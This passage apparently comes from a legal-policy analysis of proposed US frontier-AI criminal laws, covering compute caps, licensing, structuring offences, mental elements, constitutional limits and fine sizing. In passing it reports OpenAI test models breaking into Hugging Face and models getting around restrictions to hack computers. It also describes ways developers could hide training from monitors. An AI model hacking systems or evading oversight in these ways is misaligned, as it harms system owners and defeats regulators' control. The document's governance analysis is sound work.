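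The developer planning a run of 2 × 10^26 FLOP would break the law by starting during the pause, and would need the department's permission afterwards. Even with permission, the finished model would apparently be illegal under the separate ban on precursor traits if it could automate AI research. Developers cannot be sure before training which abilities a model will acquire, so a company could obtain a licence, follow every condition and still end up with a model it is forbidden to possess. The bill would be fairer and easier to enforce if it gave such a company a fixed period to report the model and either hand it over or remove the forbidden ability.

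### Prison and the "corporate death penalty"

According to the sponsors' summaries, anyone who tries to violate or circumvent the bans and the pause could face up to 20 years in prison. Press accounts describe a narrower group. Tom's Guide reports that prison terms would apply only to certain company decisionmakers and unaffiliated individuals, and only if they violated the law recklessly. Reason also reports that recklessness is sufficient. Others could face a 10-year ban from the AI industry, according to The Standard. By these accounts, an executive who approved a forbidden run, or a hobbyist working alone, would risk prison, while an engineer who carried out the executive's order would probably risk only the industry ban.

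Recklessness is easier to prove than intent, but in American criminal law it generally still requires that the accused was aware of the risk. A developer that never tests its model can therefore argue that it was merely careless, while one that tests thoroughly, finds signs of a forbidden trait and carries on has created evidence for the prosecution. The bill reduces the advantage of not testing by having the department monitor frontier systems at every stage, but it would work better if failing to test were itself an offence.

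The sponsors compare the 20-year maximum to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. The comparison is loose, because the AI bill has a shorter sentence and a lower standard of fault. Since 2004, the Atomic Energy Act has punished the nuclear offence with 25 years to life in prison, but only when the accused acted knowingly.

For companies, the sponsors promise a "corporate death penalty". MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* explains the phrase as a legal action that forces a company to dissolve, cancels its charter and permanently ends its business. Tom's Guide describes the penalty as the loss of authorisation to operate, which is less final because a company that lost only its permission to develop AI could continue in other businesses. American companies usually get their charters from a state, often Delaware, but Schlangen refers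 to "federally chartered AI companies", which suggests a system like the one for national banks, where a federal regulator issues the charter and can take it away.

The state could also seize intellectual property and other assets associated with a violation. This may be the most useful of the penalties on companies, because seizing the weights would take away the forbidden model, provided no other copies existed. The bill also requires the department to supervise the destruction of any superintelligence.

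### Daily fines under the Hawley–Blumenthal bill

Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, S. 2938, in 2025. According to Congress Docket, a bill-tracking website, it would give the Department of Energy 90 days from enactment to set up a testing programme for systems trained with more than 10^26 operations. Testers would attack a model using sophisticated attackers' methods, partly in classified conditions, and then give the developer a formal report on the risks they found. The copy of the bill at Congress.wiki also provides for blind evaluations and independent assessors where feasible.

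A developer could not deploy a covered system unless it complied with the programme. Congress Docket puts the minimum fine for violations at $1 million a day, whereas the state laws set maximum fines. A year of unlawful deployment would cost at least $365 million, a thousand times what New York would charge over the same period for a missing disclosure statement.

The bill is closer to compulsory testing than to licensing, because a developer must comply with the programme to deploy a model but does not need an official's consent to train it. Its strongest restriction also takes effect only at deployment. The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face were still under test, so a ban on deployment would not have prevented the attack. A company could also train a very capable model and avoid the ban indefinitely by keeping the model for its own research. Sanders and Casar close that gap by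 covering internal use.

Hawley and Blumenthal's bill leaves the bigger decisions for later. The programme would help Congress judge whether AI might escape human oversight, and would propose regulatory options, including nationalisation. Its plan for a permanent framework would also have to propose continuous monitoring of hardware and cloud computing, according to LegisLetter's *S. 2938*, a page on another bill-tracking site. A regulator would need that kind of monitoring to enforce a limit on training, so the bill could produce evidence for a compute limit and the means to enforce it without creating the limit itself.

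### Other drafts

Proposals for permits are older than either bill. In April 2024 the Center for AI Policy, a Washington advocacy group, published the Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act, a model statute for legislators to borrow from. It proposed a federal agency to issue permits for the most capable systems, civil and criminal penalties, including prison, and emergency powers to stop dangerous development. Sanders and Casar go further by proposing an immediate pause and permanent bans.

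Other members of Congress have included frontier AI in much broader legislative packages. A draft from Sen. Blackburn's office would create an "advanced artificial intelligence evaluation program" and make participation mandatory, as the Hawley–Blumenthal bill would. The draft's "Criminal prohibitions" section is in a different title, which deals with AI companions for minors. In the House, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Obernolte and Trahan, 2026), a discussion draft from a California Republican and a Massachusetts Democrat, devotes its first title to governing frontier AI.

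The table sets the three prohibitions in the Sanders–Casar bill beside the Hawley–Blumenthal bill.

| Provision | Forbidden act | Trigger | Mental element | Company penalty | Individual penalty | Status in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sanders–Casar: superintelligence | Developing, deploying, acquiring or distributing it | Exceeds humans in most domains, or could destroy or disempower humanity | Recklessness, for prison | Loss of authorisation to operate; forfeiture | Up to 20 years for decisionmakers and unaffiliated individuals; 10-year industry ban for some others | In committee in both chambers |
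| Sanders–Casar: precursor traits | Developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system that has one | Any one of six listed traits | As above | As above | As above | As above |
| Sanders–Casar: pause | Training, modifying or fine-tuning an advanced system; deploying an unreleased one | At least 10^25 operations | As above | As above | As above | As above |
| Hawley–Blumenthal | Deploying without complying with the testing programme | More than 10^26 operations | None specified | At least $1 million a day | No prison term | Introduced in the Senate; no floor debate |

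Of the four rows, only the pause resembles a compute limit. It is also the only one under which a developer could calculate before starting whether the training run itself would be a crime.

### Would the bans catch today's systems?

Schlangen mainly objects that the Sanders–Casar bill would outlaw AI that companies already use. He cites the sponsors' press release, in which they assert that existing models can get around restrictions to hack into computers and can "automate research to build smarter AI". The bill lists both abilities as forbidden traits. He also cites a November 2026 estimate by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as models had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research. Schlangen wrote that people could argue about whether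 this amounts to "greatly" accelerating research, but that the bill also covers any system that can "automate" it.

Casar responds that the bill would not pause all AI, and he has spoken hopefully of medical breakthroughs. That is a fair reply about the pause, since smaller systems fall below the compute threshold. It does not address the precursor traits, which have no such threshold. Casar's other statements suggest that he wants the bill to cover some existing abilities. When he introduced it, he said it would "immediately halt" dangerous capabilities, including AI's capacity to develop new AI in place of humans.

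If that is the intention, the bill is less vague than Schlangen suggests but more drastic than a ban on a hypothetical machine. The sponsors expect the department to supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, which implies that a company could repair an existing model instead of destroying it. A criminal statute should make that option explicit and set a date by which owners must comply. Without those provisions, or an exemption for existing models like the one in MIRI's draft, prosecutors would have to choose which of many technical offenders to charge, and a court might find the definition unconstitutionally vague.

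Schlangen also objects that the bill bases punishment on what systems could do, not on harm they have done. This objection is weaker, because the law already treats other dangerous things this way. The chemical weapons statutes make possession a crime whether or not anyone gets hurt, and a ban that applied only after a catastrophe could not prevent it. But those statutes clearly exempt ordinary peaceful use, and the list of precursor traits so far does not. AI that finds weaknesses in software, for instance, is as useful to a bank's security team as to a thief.

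### Acting before other countries do

Other critics accept much of the case that superintelligence is dangerous but doubt that the United States should act alone. Gary Marcus, an AI researcher and author, told the Senate in 2023 that the country needed an AI agency. He repeated this on the day the bill was announced, in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (Marcus, 2026). He accepted that a temporary pause, perhaps of several years, might be necessary, but opposed a permanent, unilateral ban. He wrote this before the bill's text came out. The sponsors later dropped "match or exceed" from their description, but the ban remained permanent. Roll Call reported that Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, praised the sponsors for taking superintelligence seriously but preferred "a more measured approach". He had already called for an enforceable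 and verifiable deal between Presidents Trump and Xi.

Casar acknowledged that some people, including in the technology industry, had objected to a mandatory pause at home without an international agreement. He replied that no other industry relies on voluntary commitments based on each company's tolerance for risk. That is a good argument against self-regulation, but it doesn't answer the worry that the work will move abroad. The bill addresses that worry by requiring the new department to work with the State Department on international agreements, and by directing the government to use export controls and coordination with allies against superintelligence elsewhere.

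Agreements take years, and the pause would begin before one was in place. In the meantime, the bill's ban on funding could provide some protection, because an American investor who paid for a forbidden system in another country would arguably violate it. The ban would not stop a foreign company with foreign money and its own chips. Whether the risk is worth taking depends partly on how many such companies could train a frontier model without American hardware, and on whether a pause in the country with the leading laboratories would make a treaty easier to reach. The sponsors assume it would. A less confident drafter could delay the criminal penalties until a treaty takes effect.

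### Who would control the licences

A licensing law gives great power to whoever grants the licences. Under the Sanders–Casar bill, that would be a cabinet secretary, whom the president chooses and can dismiss. A president could use the department to favour a friendly company, obstruct a critic's laboratory, or approve every application. The last is plausible under Trump, who told the UN General Assembly in September 2026 that "We will only encourage superintelligence", according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*. His Executive Order 14409 also rules out mandatory licensing before companies release new models.

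Trump was partly talking about vocabulary. He had instructed his administration to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" in its documents, so the term in official papers may now mean any AI. A statute that banned superintelligence without defining it could then be read as banning all AI.

To guard against a politicised department, the sponsors propose an advisory board of AI experts to give independent scientific and technical advice, but the secretary could ignore that advice. Stronger protections would include published criteria for granting a licence, a deadline for each decision, written reasons for a refusal and an appeal to a court. The statute should also specify what happens when the department fails to respond, which the two treaty drafts with approval rules handle differently. For a criminal offence, it is safer to treat no response as a refusal and let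 the applicant ask a judge to order a decision, because otherwise an understaffed office could approve a dangerous run by failing to process the application.

A compute threshold limits political discretion over which training runs are covered, because an official cannot easily pretend that a run of 10^24 FLOP exceeded 10^25. The annual adjustment restores some of that discretion, since a secretary could raise the threshold until it covered nobody.

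### Prospects in Congress

Several current employees of AI companies have endorsed the bill, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, who works on safety at OpenAI, argued that nobody should gamble on a technology that could turn out either very well or very badly. Swante Scholz, a Google DeepMind engineer speaking only for himself, said he thought an existential catastrophe was the most likely outcome of the present course.

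The same report described the bill as unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress. In November, the Senate version was still in the Commerce, Science, and Transportation Committee, and the House version was in the Oversight and Government Reform Committee. Landes reported in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* that Democrats had won both chambers in that month's elections. Representative Yassamin Ansari of Arizona, an original backer of the bill, wants a pause and a ban at the top of the party's agenda. But if the bill has not passed when the current Congress ends in January 2027, it will lapse and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it. If Congress passed it, Trump could veto it, and overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in both chambers.

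In an interview released on 11 November, Casar proposed a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, the process in which AI designs and builds better AI, and thought it might attract Republican votes. The existing bill offers little to build on because, as Schlangen noticed, it uses the phrase "recursive self-improvement" once and never defines it. A compute limit would not supply a definition either, since an AI system could discover a better training method through many small experiments, each far below 10^25 FLOP. A skinny bill would therefore have to regulate how laboratories use AI in their own research, and prosecutors would need to establish how much of the work the AI had done.

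## Defining the offence

Recursive self-improvement would be hard to define as an offence and harder to prove. Drafters could instead prohibit one of four simpler acts: exceeding a FLOP limit, training without a licence, holding an undeclared cluster of chips, or building a system with banned capabilities. Their choice determines what evidence prosecutors will need.

### What the prosecutor must prove

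To prove a breach of a FLOP limit, the prosecutor must show that the defendant conducted a training run and that the run's total operations exceeded the statutory figure. "Training run" needs a definition, because a laboratory's computers also answer customers' queries and test finished models. Scher and colleagues define it as any computational process that optimises a model's parameters, which includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The statute must also define an operation. An H100 does 8-bit arithmetic about twice as fast as 16-bit arithmetic, so a developer might argue that an 8-bit operation should count as half an operation. Scher and colleagues count operations either as performed or as 16-bit equivalents, whichever gives the higher total.

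The prosecution must also prove that the developer had no licence for the training, which the regulator can show from its own register. In the United States, it may be harder to prove that the developer knew it was unlicensed. In *Ruan v. United States* (2022), a case about doctors who prescribed opioids, the Supreme Court held that the statutory words "knowingly or intentionally" also applied to the lack of authorisation. A company that honestly believed its licence covered a second training run could rely on *Ruan* to argue that it lacked the required knowledge, unless the statute made clear that a mistake about the licence is no defence.

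If the offence is holding an undeclared cluster, nobody has to prove what the chips were doing. An inspector counts them, adds up their capacity and checks the register of declared facilities. The difficulty is deciding which chips belong together. In MIRI's draft, chips form a covered cluster if they exceed 16 H100-equivalents in total speed or memory and either share a site, have connections faster than 25 gigabits a second, or are networked to work together. Three eight-chip servers in one building would count as one cluster even if they belonged to three unrelated tenants, so an implementing law would have to say whether the landlord or the tenants must declare it.

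Enforcing a ban on capabilities would require expert evidence about what the model can do, and the defence could call experts who had tested it differently. Because a model's abilities are hard to predict before training, a prosecutor might prove that the model had a forbidden ability but not that anyone expected it.

The most workable statute would probably forbid training above the FLOP limit without a licence. It would also make failing to declare a computing cluster a separate offence, for cases where investigators find the hardware but not the records. A model's capabilities are a better basis for an order to stop using it than for a prison sentence.

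### From operations to chip-days

Investigators can count chips and days more easily than operations, so a drafter needs to convert operations into chip-days. An H100 working at 40 per cent of full speed performs about 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, or about 3.5 × 10^19 a day. Performing 10^24 operations would therefore take about 29,000 chip-days, which could mean 1,000 chips for 29 days or 16 chips for about five years.

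| FLOP limit | Chip-days | Time on 16 chips | Time on 1,000 chips | Time on 10,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | 29,000 | 5 years | 29 days | 3 days |
| 10^25 | 290,000 | 50 years | 9.5 months | 29 days |
| 10^26 | 2.9 million | 500 years | 8 years | 9.5 months |
| 10^27 | 29 million | 5,000 years | 79 years | 8 years |

The table covers the range of outright bans that campaigners and researchers have proposed. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of ways to enforce AI agreements, lists four such proposals, with limits from 10^24 to 10^27.

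The same arithmetic gives a limit for undeclared clusters. The drafter decides how long a hidden run could last before being discovered and divides the chip-days by that time. If the answer is three years, a training limit of 10^24 FLOP requires owners to declare any cluster above about 26 chips, while a limit of 10^26 requires it only above about 2,600. The difference matters for enforcement because Scher and colleagues expect sites with 10,000 chips to be fairly easy to find, are unsure about 1,000, and think the search may become quite difficult below 100. A country that adopted California's figure as its cap would not need to search university laboratories, but a well-funded laboratory might reach MIRI's limit of 16 chips.

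The result depends heavily on the assumptions. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 chips could reach 10^24 FLOP in two years, assuming 8-bit arithmetic and half of the chips' peak speed. On those figures, a three-year margin allows only about 11 undeclared chips. A cautious drafter would use the faster estimate, since people hiding a training run have a strong reason to use their hardware efficiently.

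A threshold for each cluster also fails if an owner can keep many small clusters. A hundred sites of 16 chips would each be within MIRI's limit, but together they could reach 10^24 FLOP in about 18 days if the connections between them did not slow the work. Under MIRI's draft, chips networked to work together therefore count as one cluster wherever they are. The draft also forbids splitting up a cluster or rotating chips among sites to avoid monitoring.

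### Counting the parts of a run together

A developer who wants to exceed 10^24 FLOP could train a model to 9 × 10^23, save it, and start a "new" run from the saved weights. The American state laws add later training to the original total, which covers this case if one company does all the training. A criminal statute should attach the running total to the model, so that the count does not restart at zero when a subsidiary or a friendly buyer continues the training. Anyone who passed on weights would then need to supply a record of the compute used to train them, and a buyer who relied on a false record would have a defence.

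MIRI's draft is less complete on this point. It caps each post-training run at 10^23 FLOP but does not specify whether successive runs on one model count together. Inspectors approve every run above 10^22 FLOP, so they might notice ten runs of 9 × 10^22 FLOP on the same model, but a prosecutor could not charge anyone with exceeding the cap under this definition.

Fine-tuning is harder to cover because so many people do it. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) notes that it usually takes little compute compared with the original training, and that measuring it every time another company adapts a model would be impractical. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) found a statistically significant gain of about 2 per cent once fine-tuning reached 14.4 per cent of the original compute, and recommended counting it above 15 per cent.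 That percentage would have to apply to the sum of all fine-tuning. Otherwise, ten rounds at 14 per cent each would more than double the compute used to train the model without any of them counting.

In distillation, a developer trains a new model (the "student") on the outputs of an existing one (the "teacher"), which gives the student some of the teacher's abilities for much less compute. *Keep the Future Human* (2023), which proposes limits on both training and running AI, adds the teacher's training compute to the student's total. This rule would be far too broad for a criminal law with a limit of 10^24 FLOP. Many existing models exceed that limit, so anyone who used one to train a toy chatbot on a laptop would commit the offence as soon as training began. Pistillo and Villalobos suggest allowing for a compute saving of up to ten times, so that a distilled model trained with 2 × 10^23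 FLOP could count as 2 × 10^24. A statute would need to replace "up to" with a fixed multiplier. It could also apply the multiplier only above some minimum, such as 10^22 FLOP, to exempt projects like the toy chatbot.

Some ways of improving a model's performance fall outside any definition of training. Pistillo and Villalobos estimated that spending 100 to 1,000 times more compute than is optimal when a model answers questions can usually replace about 99 per cent of its training compute. Neither Executive Order 14110 nor the EU AI Act counted this extra compute. Including it in a training offence would make it an offence to run a busy chatbot service, so a legislature worried about this method should regulate large-scale use separately.

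If the statute counts operations per model rather than per building, moving work between sites does not change the legal total, but it does make the total harder to see. *Beyond Training* (2026) describes methods that need so little communication between sites that each site's activity could look like ordinary computing. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) uses the term "compute structuring" for splitting a run among several cloud companies to avoid a reporting threshold. The term comes from banking, where American prosecutors have dealt with the same problem for forty years.

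### The gambler's cheques

American banks must report cash transactions above $10,000. Under the eCFR's *Aggregation* rule, a bank must treat several transactions as one if it knows they are by or for the same person and total more than $10,000 in a day. FinCEN, the US Treasury bureau that administers the rule, gives the example of someone who pays $5,000 into his own account and $6,000 into his employer's. In another FinCEN example, a customer hands $7,000 to each of two agents of the same money-transfer company. Neither agent knows about the other payment, but the company knows about both.

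If a developer splits a training run between two cloud companies with no common parent, each company would see only half the run and neither would have anything to report. The law must therefore require the developer to add up the computing used at both, and the regulator must receive both companies' records.

Customers soon learned to keep their deposits small. Before 1986, prosecutors had to use general laws against people who split transactions in this way. In *United States v. Tobon-Builes* (1983), they used the false-statements law against a man who bought about 21 cheques under various names to conceal $185,200. That prosecution succeeded, but the U.S. Department of Justice's *Structuring* reports that several appeal courts did not regard splitting as a crime. Congress then made it an offence to structure a transaction "for the purpose of evading" the reporting rule. A separate section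 set the penalty for anyone "willfully violating" the law.

The word "willfully" decided the U.S. Supreme Court's *Ratzlaf v. United States* (1994). Waldemar Ratzlaf lost $160,000 at blackjack in a Nevada casino and came back a week later with $100,000 in cash. When a casino official told him that cash above $10,000 had to be reported, he went to several banks and bought cashier's cheques for $9,500 each. The judge told the jury that the government had to prove he knew about the banks' duty to report, but not that he knew splitting the money was illegal, and the jury convicted him.

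The Supreme Court reversed the conviction by five votes to four. Justice Ginsburg, for the majority, reasoned that "willfully" had to add something to "for the purpose of evading", and that the government must therefore prove Ratzlaf knew that structuring was unlawful. She rejected the view that structuring is always obviously wicked, since a shopkeeper might deposit $9,500 twice a week to avoid a tax audit, and others might fear that a bank's report would attract burglars. Justice Blackmun dissented, arguing that someone who goes from bank to bank to avoid a report can hardly claim not to know that the law regulates such payments.

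Prosecutors had to drop many pending cases because investigators had not collected evidence that the defendants knew the law. Congress removed "willfully" from the structuring offence that September. Prosecutors now need to prove only that the defendant's purpose was to evade the reporting requirement. The U.S. Code sets a maximum sentence of five years, or ten in aggravated cases, such as a pattern of illegal activity involving more than $100,000 in a year.

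A compute statute should copy the amended version and leave out "willfully", but the cash rule does not transfer directly to a compute cap. A company that deliberately trains two separate models at 9 × 10^23 FLOP each, because the limit is 10^24, is obeying the law, and a statute that punished everyone who stayed below the limit on purpose would punish that company. The offence should therefore cover dividing or disguising work on a single model so that its total appears lower. Requiring a purpose to evade would protect a developer who divides work for an innocent reason, such as a cloud company running out of chips halfway through.

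### Attempts, suppliers and false declarations

Suppose the limit is 10^26 FLOP and a developer starts a run of 2 × 10^26 FLOP on 100,000 chips. The run passes the limit on day 29. If exceeding the limit is the only offence, police who arrive on day 20 will find no completed crime, even if they have the company's written plan. An attempt offence allows them to act sooner, but US federal law has no general attempt offence, so the statute must create one.

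Attempt usually requires intent, so an executive who recklessly ignored warnings that a run might exceed the limit would commit no offence until it did. One solution is to make it a separate crime to start a run that the developer's own plans show will exceed the limit. The offence would be complete when the run starts, which matters because nobody can undo the training afterwards.

Conspiracy applies even earlier. Under the general US federal statute, people who agree to commit a federal crime can be punished once one of them takes a step towards carrying it out. Two founders who agreed to an illegal training run and then signed a lease for the data centre would meet that test. The prosecutor would still need evidence that they had agreed to exceed the limit, not just to build a large computer.

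To cover suppliers, a drafter can start with the structuring statute, which also punishes anyone who assists. Prosecutors charged the casino employee along with Ratzlaf and his wife. A cloud company's account manager who helped a customer divide an order among four shell companies would be in a similar position. However, *Bond* showed the danger of a broad clause. To exclude people such as electricians, the assistance offence should cover only those who supply chips, computing time, money or model weights and know that the customer intends an unlicensed run.

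A chip dealer rarely knows what a buyer will train. Cloud companies know more, but their managers could avoid liability by never asking. A duty to report large customers would solve this without treating every supplier as an accomplice. With a limit of 10^24 operations, for instance, a company could be required to report any customer whose billing records show at least 2,900 chip-days of use, a tenth of the limit.

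False declarations also need their own offence. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) gives the example of a developer who claims to use 20 per cent of a data centre for training and 80 per cent for serving customers, when the whole site is training one model. A developer who did this with 1,000 H100s for 29 days would declare 2 × 10^23 FLOP but use 10^24. A prosecutor could prove that the 20 per cent figure was false without establishing the exact total. US law already punishes knowing and wilful false statements to federal agencies, but a specific offence could drop the wilfulness requirement and cover statements to foreign or international inspectors.

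### Honest miscounts

Developers can easily misjudge a training run's total compute by a small amount. When hardware fails, engineers go back to the last saved copy of the model and repeat the lost work. A run planned at 9.5 × 10^23 FLOP would pass 10^24 if failures added 8 per cent. The repeated work does not improve the model, so the statute should specify whether it counts towards the threshold. Counting everything would be simpler, because a rule that excluded repeated work would let any defendant dispute how much of the total to exclude.

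Whether the company in this example has committed a crime depends on the mental element.

| Mental element | What the accused must have had in mind | Company that counted carefully but made a mistake | Company that never counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intent | The aim of exceeding the limit | Not guilty | Not guilty, unless exceeding the limit was the plan |
| Knowledge | Awareness that the run would exceed the limit, or already had | Not guilty if it stops on discovering the mistake | Guilty only if it strongly suspected the truth and avoided finding out |
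| Recklessness | Awareness of a serious risk, which the accused ignored | Not guilty, unless it ignored a warning | Guilty if it saw the risk |
| Strict liability | Nothing | Guilty | Guilty |

An intent requirement is too lenient on a company that doesn't care about the limit. A knowledge requirement is better, since American courts treat deliberate ignorance as knowledge, but the prosecutor must show that someone took steps to avoid learning the truth. Recklessness doesn't require that proof, and it seems the right standard for serious criminal liability when the act may be irreversible.

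Strict liability has the strongest effect on behaviour, because a company that cannot plead a mistake will measure carefully and stop well short of the limit. But if the penalty includes prison, strict liability also sends careful people there, and courts resist that. In *Staples v. United States* (1994), the US Supreme Court refused to read a gun law carrying up to ten years in prison as a strict-liability offence, and required proof that the owner knew the rifle could fire automatically. Congress can override this presumption against strict liability with clear words. Canada's Parliament has less freedom, because the Supreme Court of Canada held in 1985 that a law violates the constitution if it allows imprisonment without a defence of due care.

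A drafter can get most of the benefit of strict liability through civil penalties, while reserving prosecution for people who were at least reckless. Two other provisions would help honest developers. The law could require developers to meter every large run and make it an offence not to, which would remove any advantage in not counting. It could also give a company that discovers an overrun a short period to stop, report it and hand over the weights without facing prosecution. That period should start when the company first has evidence of the overrun, because otherwise managers will have an incentive to delay discovering it.

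### Clear enough for a criminal court

The US Constitution does not allow punishment under a law so vague that ordinary people cannot tell what it forbids, or so vague that it leaves police and prosecutors to decide. Article 7 of the European Convention on Human Rights imposes a similar requirement. A numerical limit fits these requirements well if the statute defines which operations count, what a run is and how to add up the operations.

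Capability bans are much more vulnerable to vagueness challenges. In *Johnson v. United States* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down a sentencing clause about crimes presenting "a serious potential risk of physical injury" because judges had to imagine a typical version of each crime and then guess how much risk was too much. The Sanders–Casar bill's clause about any characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence seems to require the same kind of guess. The six traits the bill lists are more specific, and a list without the general clause would have a better chance of surviving. Requiring knowledge or recklessness also helps, since courts are more willing to accept an imprecise law if it applies only to people who understood what they were doing. But this requirement cannot fix a term that has no settled meaning, because a defendant cannot know that their conduct is prohibited if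 the statute does not define what it prohibits.

The definitions around a FLOP limit could still cause trouble. MIRI's draft defines AI as systems that perform tasks requiring cognition, planning or learning, which Scher and colleagues admit may be too broad and might include a spellchecker. This matters little for the training ban, since nobody trains a spellchecker with 10^24 FLOP, but it would matter more in an offence with no numerical threshold. The draft also defines AI chips to include hardware that someone could "effectively" repurpose, and leaves a more precise definition to an annex. A criminal statute needs the precise definition first. Courts will generally resolve any remaining ambiguity in the defendant's favour, as the Supreme Court noted in *Ratzlaf*.

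### Code and research as speech

American developers would also argue that training a model is a form of free speech. Their best-known precedent is *Bernstein v. United States Department of Justice* (1999). Daniel Bernstein had written an encryption program, and export rules required him to get a licence before publishing its source code online. A federal appeals panel held that source code is a means of expression and that the licensing system was an unconstitutional prior restraint, meaning a requirement to get the government's permission before speaking. The full court withdrew that opinion to rehear the case, but the government relaxed the rules and the rehearing never produced a decision. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a different appeals court agreed that the First Amendment protects source code. It also recognised that code performs functions as well as expressing ideas, so the government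 has more room to regulate it than to regulate a pamphlet.

Bernstein and Junger wanted to publish text that other programmers could read, and neither case was about running a computer. A compute limit caps the amount of arithmetic, regardless of what the data are about or what the finished model might output. Courts usually judge such laws by the test in *United States v. O'Brien* (1968), which upheld the conviction of a man who burned his draft card in protest. Under that test, the law must serve an important government purpose unrelated to suppressing expression and restrict speech no more than that purpose requires.

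Developers have a better argument in *Minneapolis Star v. Minnesota Commissioner of Revenue* (1983). The Supreme Court struck down a special tax on paper and ink that fell mainly on a few large newspapers, although the tax did not depend on what they printed. A limit on AI training also singles out a few companies by restricting something they need to produce words. The government could reply that Minnesota wanted revenue, which it could have raised from everyone, while the danger from very large models comes only from those who train them. I think a court would probably accept this reply if the government presented real evidence of the danger. It would be less sympathetic to a regulator who decided whether to license a model based on the political views in its output, so the statute should list the permitted grounds for refusal.

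Bans on research, such as the MIRI draft's ban on developing more efficient training methods, are much more vulnerable to a free-speech challenge. A rule that stops scientists from publishing such a method, or makes them ask permission first, is very similar to the one Bernstein challenged. The draft cites the "born secret" doctrine of the Atomic Energy Act, under which some information about nuclear weapons is classified from the moment anyone thinks of it. The doctrine's main test came in 1979, when a federal judge temporarily stopped *The Progressive* magazine from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The government dropped the case after others published similar information, so no appeal court ruled on it.

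An American legislature would face less legal risk if it banned large experiments but not the publication of research papers. However, better training methods would continue to spread, so the compute limit would gradually become less effective.

### When the number goes out of date

A fixed FLOP limit permits more capable models each year, because researchers keep finding ways to train with fewer operations. *Data-Centric AI Governance* (2024) cites sparse training, which skips part of the arithmetic, and argues that researchers have strong incentives to find more such savings. If methods became three times as efficient every year, then after two years a developer could match a model that takes 10^24 FLOP today with about 1.1 × 10^23 FLOP. Sixteen H100s could do in less than seven months what now takes them five years, so the cluster limit would be outdated too.

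The legislature could write a limit that adjusts automatically. An earlier draft of SB 1047, the California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, covered any model that could reasonably be expected to perform as well as one trained with 10^26 operations in 2024. This test keeps up with progress but loses the main advantage of a fixed number, because a developer would have to predict benchmark results before training and a jury would have to decide whether the prediction was reasonable. The final version returned to a fixed figure and, as Pistillo and Villalobos describe, told a state agency to update it from 2027. The EU AI Act similarly lets the European Commission amend its 10^25 threshold.

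In those laws, a new figure changes who owes duties such as testing and reporting, whereas under a criminal limit it changes who can go to prison. Constitutions restrict how far a legislature can delegate that decision. American courts are fairly permissive. In *Touby v. United States* (1991), the Supreme Court allowed the Attorney General to add drugs temporarily to the list of banned substances because Congress had required notice and specific findings about the danger. Germany is stricter. In 2016, its Federal Constitutional Court struck down a penalty clause in a beef-labelling law because it let a ministry decide which breaches were crimes.

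A statute that could survive in both countries would define the whole offence itself and let the regulator change only the compute limit, within a fixed range. For example, the legislature might set an initial limit of 10^24 FLOP and allow the regulator to move it between 10^23 and 10^25 after publishing evidence about training efficiency. A limit outside that range would need a new vote. The range would also prevent a regulator from effectively abolishing the limit by setting it higher than any developer would reach.

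No change can apply to runs that have already finished. If the limit falls from 10^24 to 5 × 10^23 while a developer's run is in progress at 7 × 10^23, the developer has done nothing wrong so far but breaks the new rule with the next operation. The statute should require it to pause on the date the change takes effect and apply for permission to continue. For an emergency change, that date could be the day the regulator notifies the operators of declared clusters. A developer hiding an undeclared cluster would receive no notice, but would have little ground to object.

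## Choosing the penalties and setting their size

A developer with a hidden cluster can ignore any change in the limit as long as it still expects to gain from breaking the law. That depends on the value of the training run, the chance of punishment and the severity of the punishment.

### What a fine has to exceed

The economist Gary Becker turned this into a formula in *Crime and Punishment* (Becker, 1974), an essay first published in 1968. He assumed that people commit an offence when they expect more from it than from any other use of their time and money. For someone who is indifferent to risk, a penalty deters if:

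chance of punishment × penalty > expected gain

Suppose a company with a turnover of $20 billion expects to gain $5 billion from a forbidden run. A fine of 3 per cent of turnover, the rate in Article 101 of the EU's AI Act, would be $600 million. Even if the company were certain to be fined, it would still be $4.4 billion better off. If the chance of punishment is 50 per cent, the fine has to exceed $10 billion for the expected penalty to outweigh the gain.

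| Chance of punishment | Fine must exceed, if the company keeps its gain | As a share of turnover | Fine must exceed, if the company also loses its gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | $5 billion | 25% | nothing |
| 80% | $6.25 billion | 31% | $1.25 billion |
| 50% | $10 billion | 50% | $5 billion |
| 25% | $20 billion | 100% | $15 billion |
| 10% | $50 billion | 250% | $45 billion |

The last column assumes that the authorities take the model away before it earns anything, which is equivalent to a $5 billion fine. The 3 per cent fine would then be enough if the chance of punishment were about 90 per cent.

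US export law instead allows a civil fine of up to twice the value of the transaction. That suits a sale of chips, which has a price, better than a training run. If a developer bought 100,000 H100s at $30,000 each for its run, the transaction would be worth $3 billion and the maximum fine would be $6 billion. If it rented the same chips to train the same model for 29 days at $2 an hour each, the transaction would be worth about $140 million and the maximum fine would be about $280 million.

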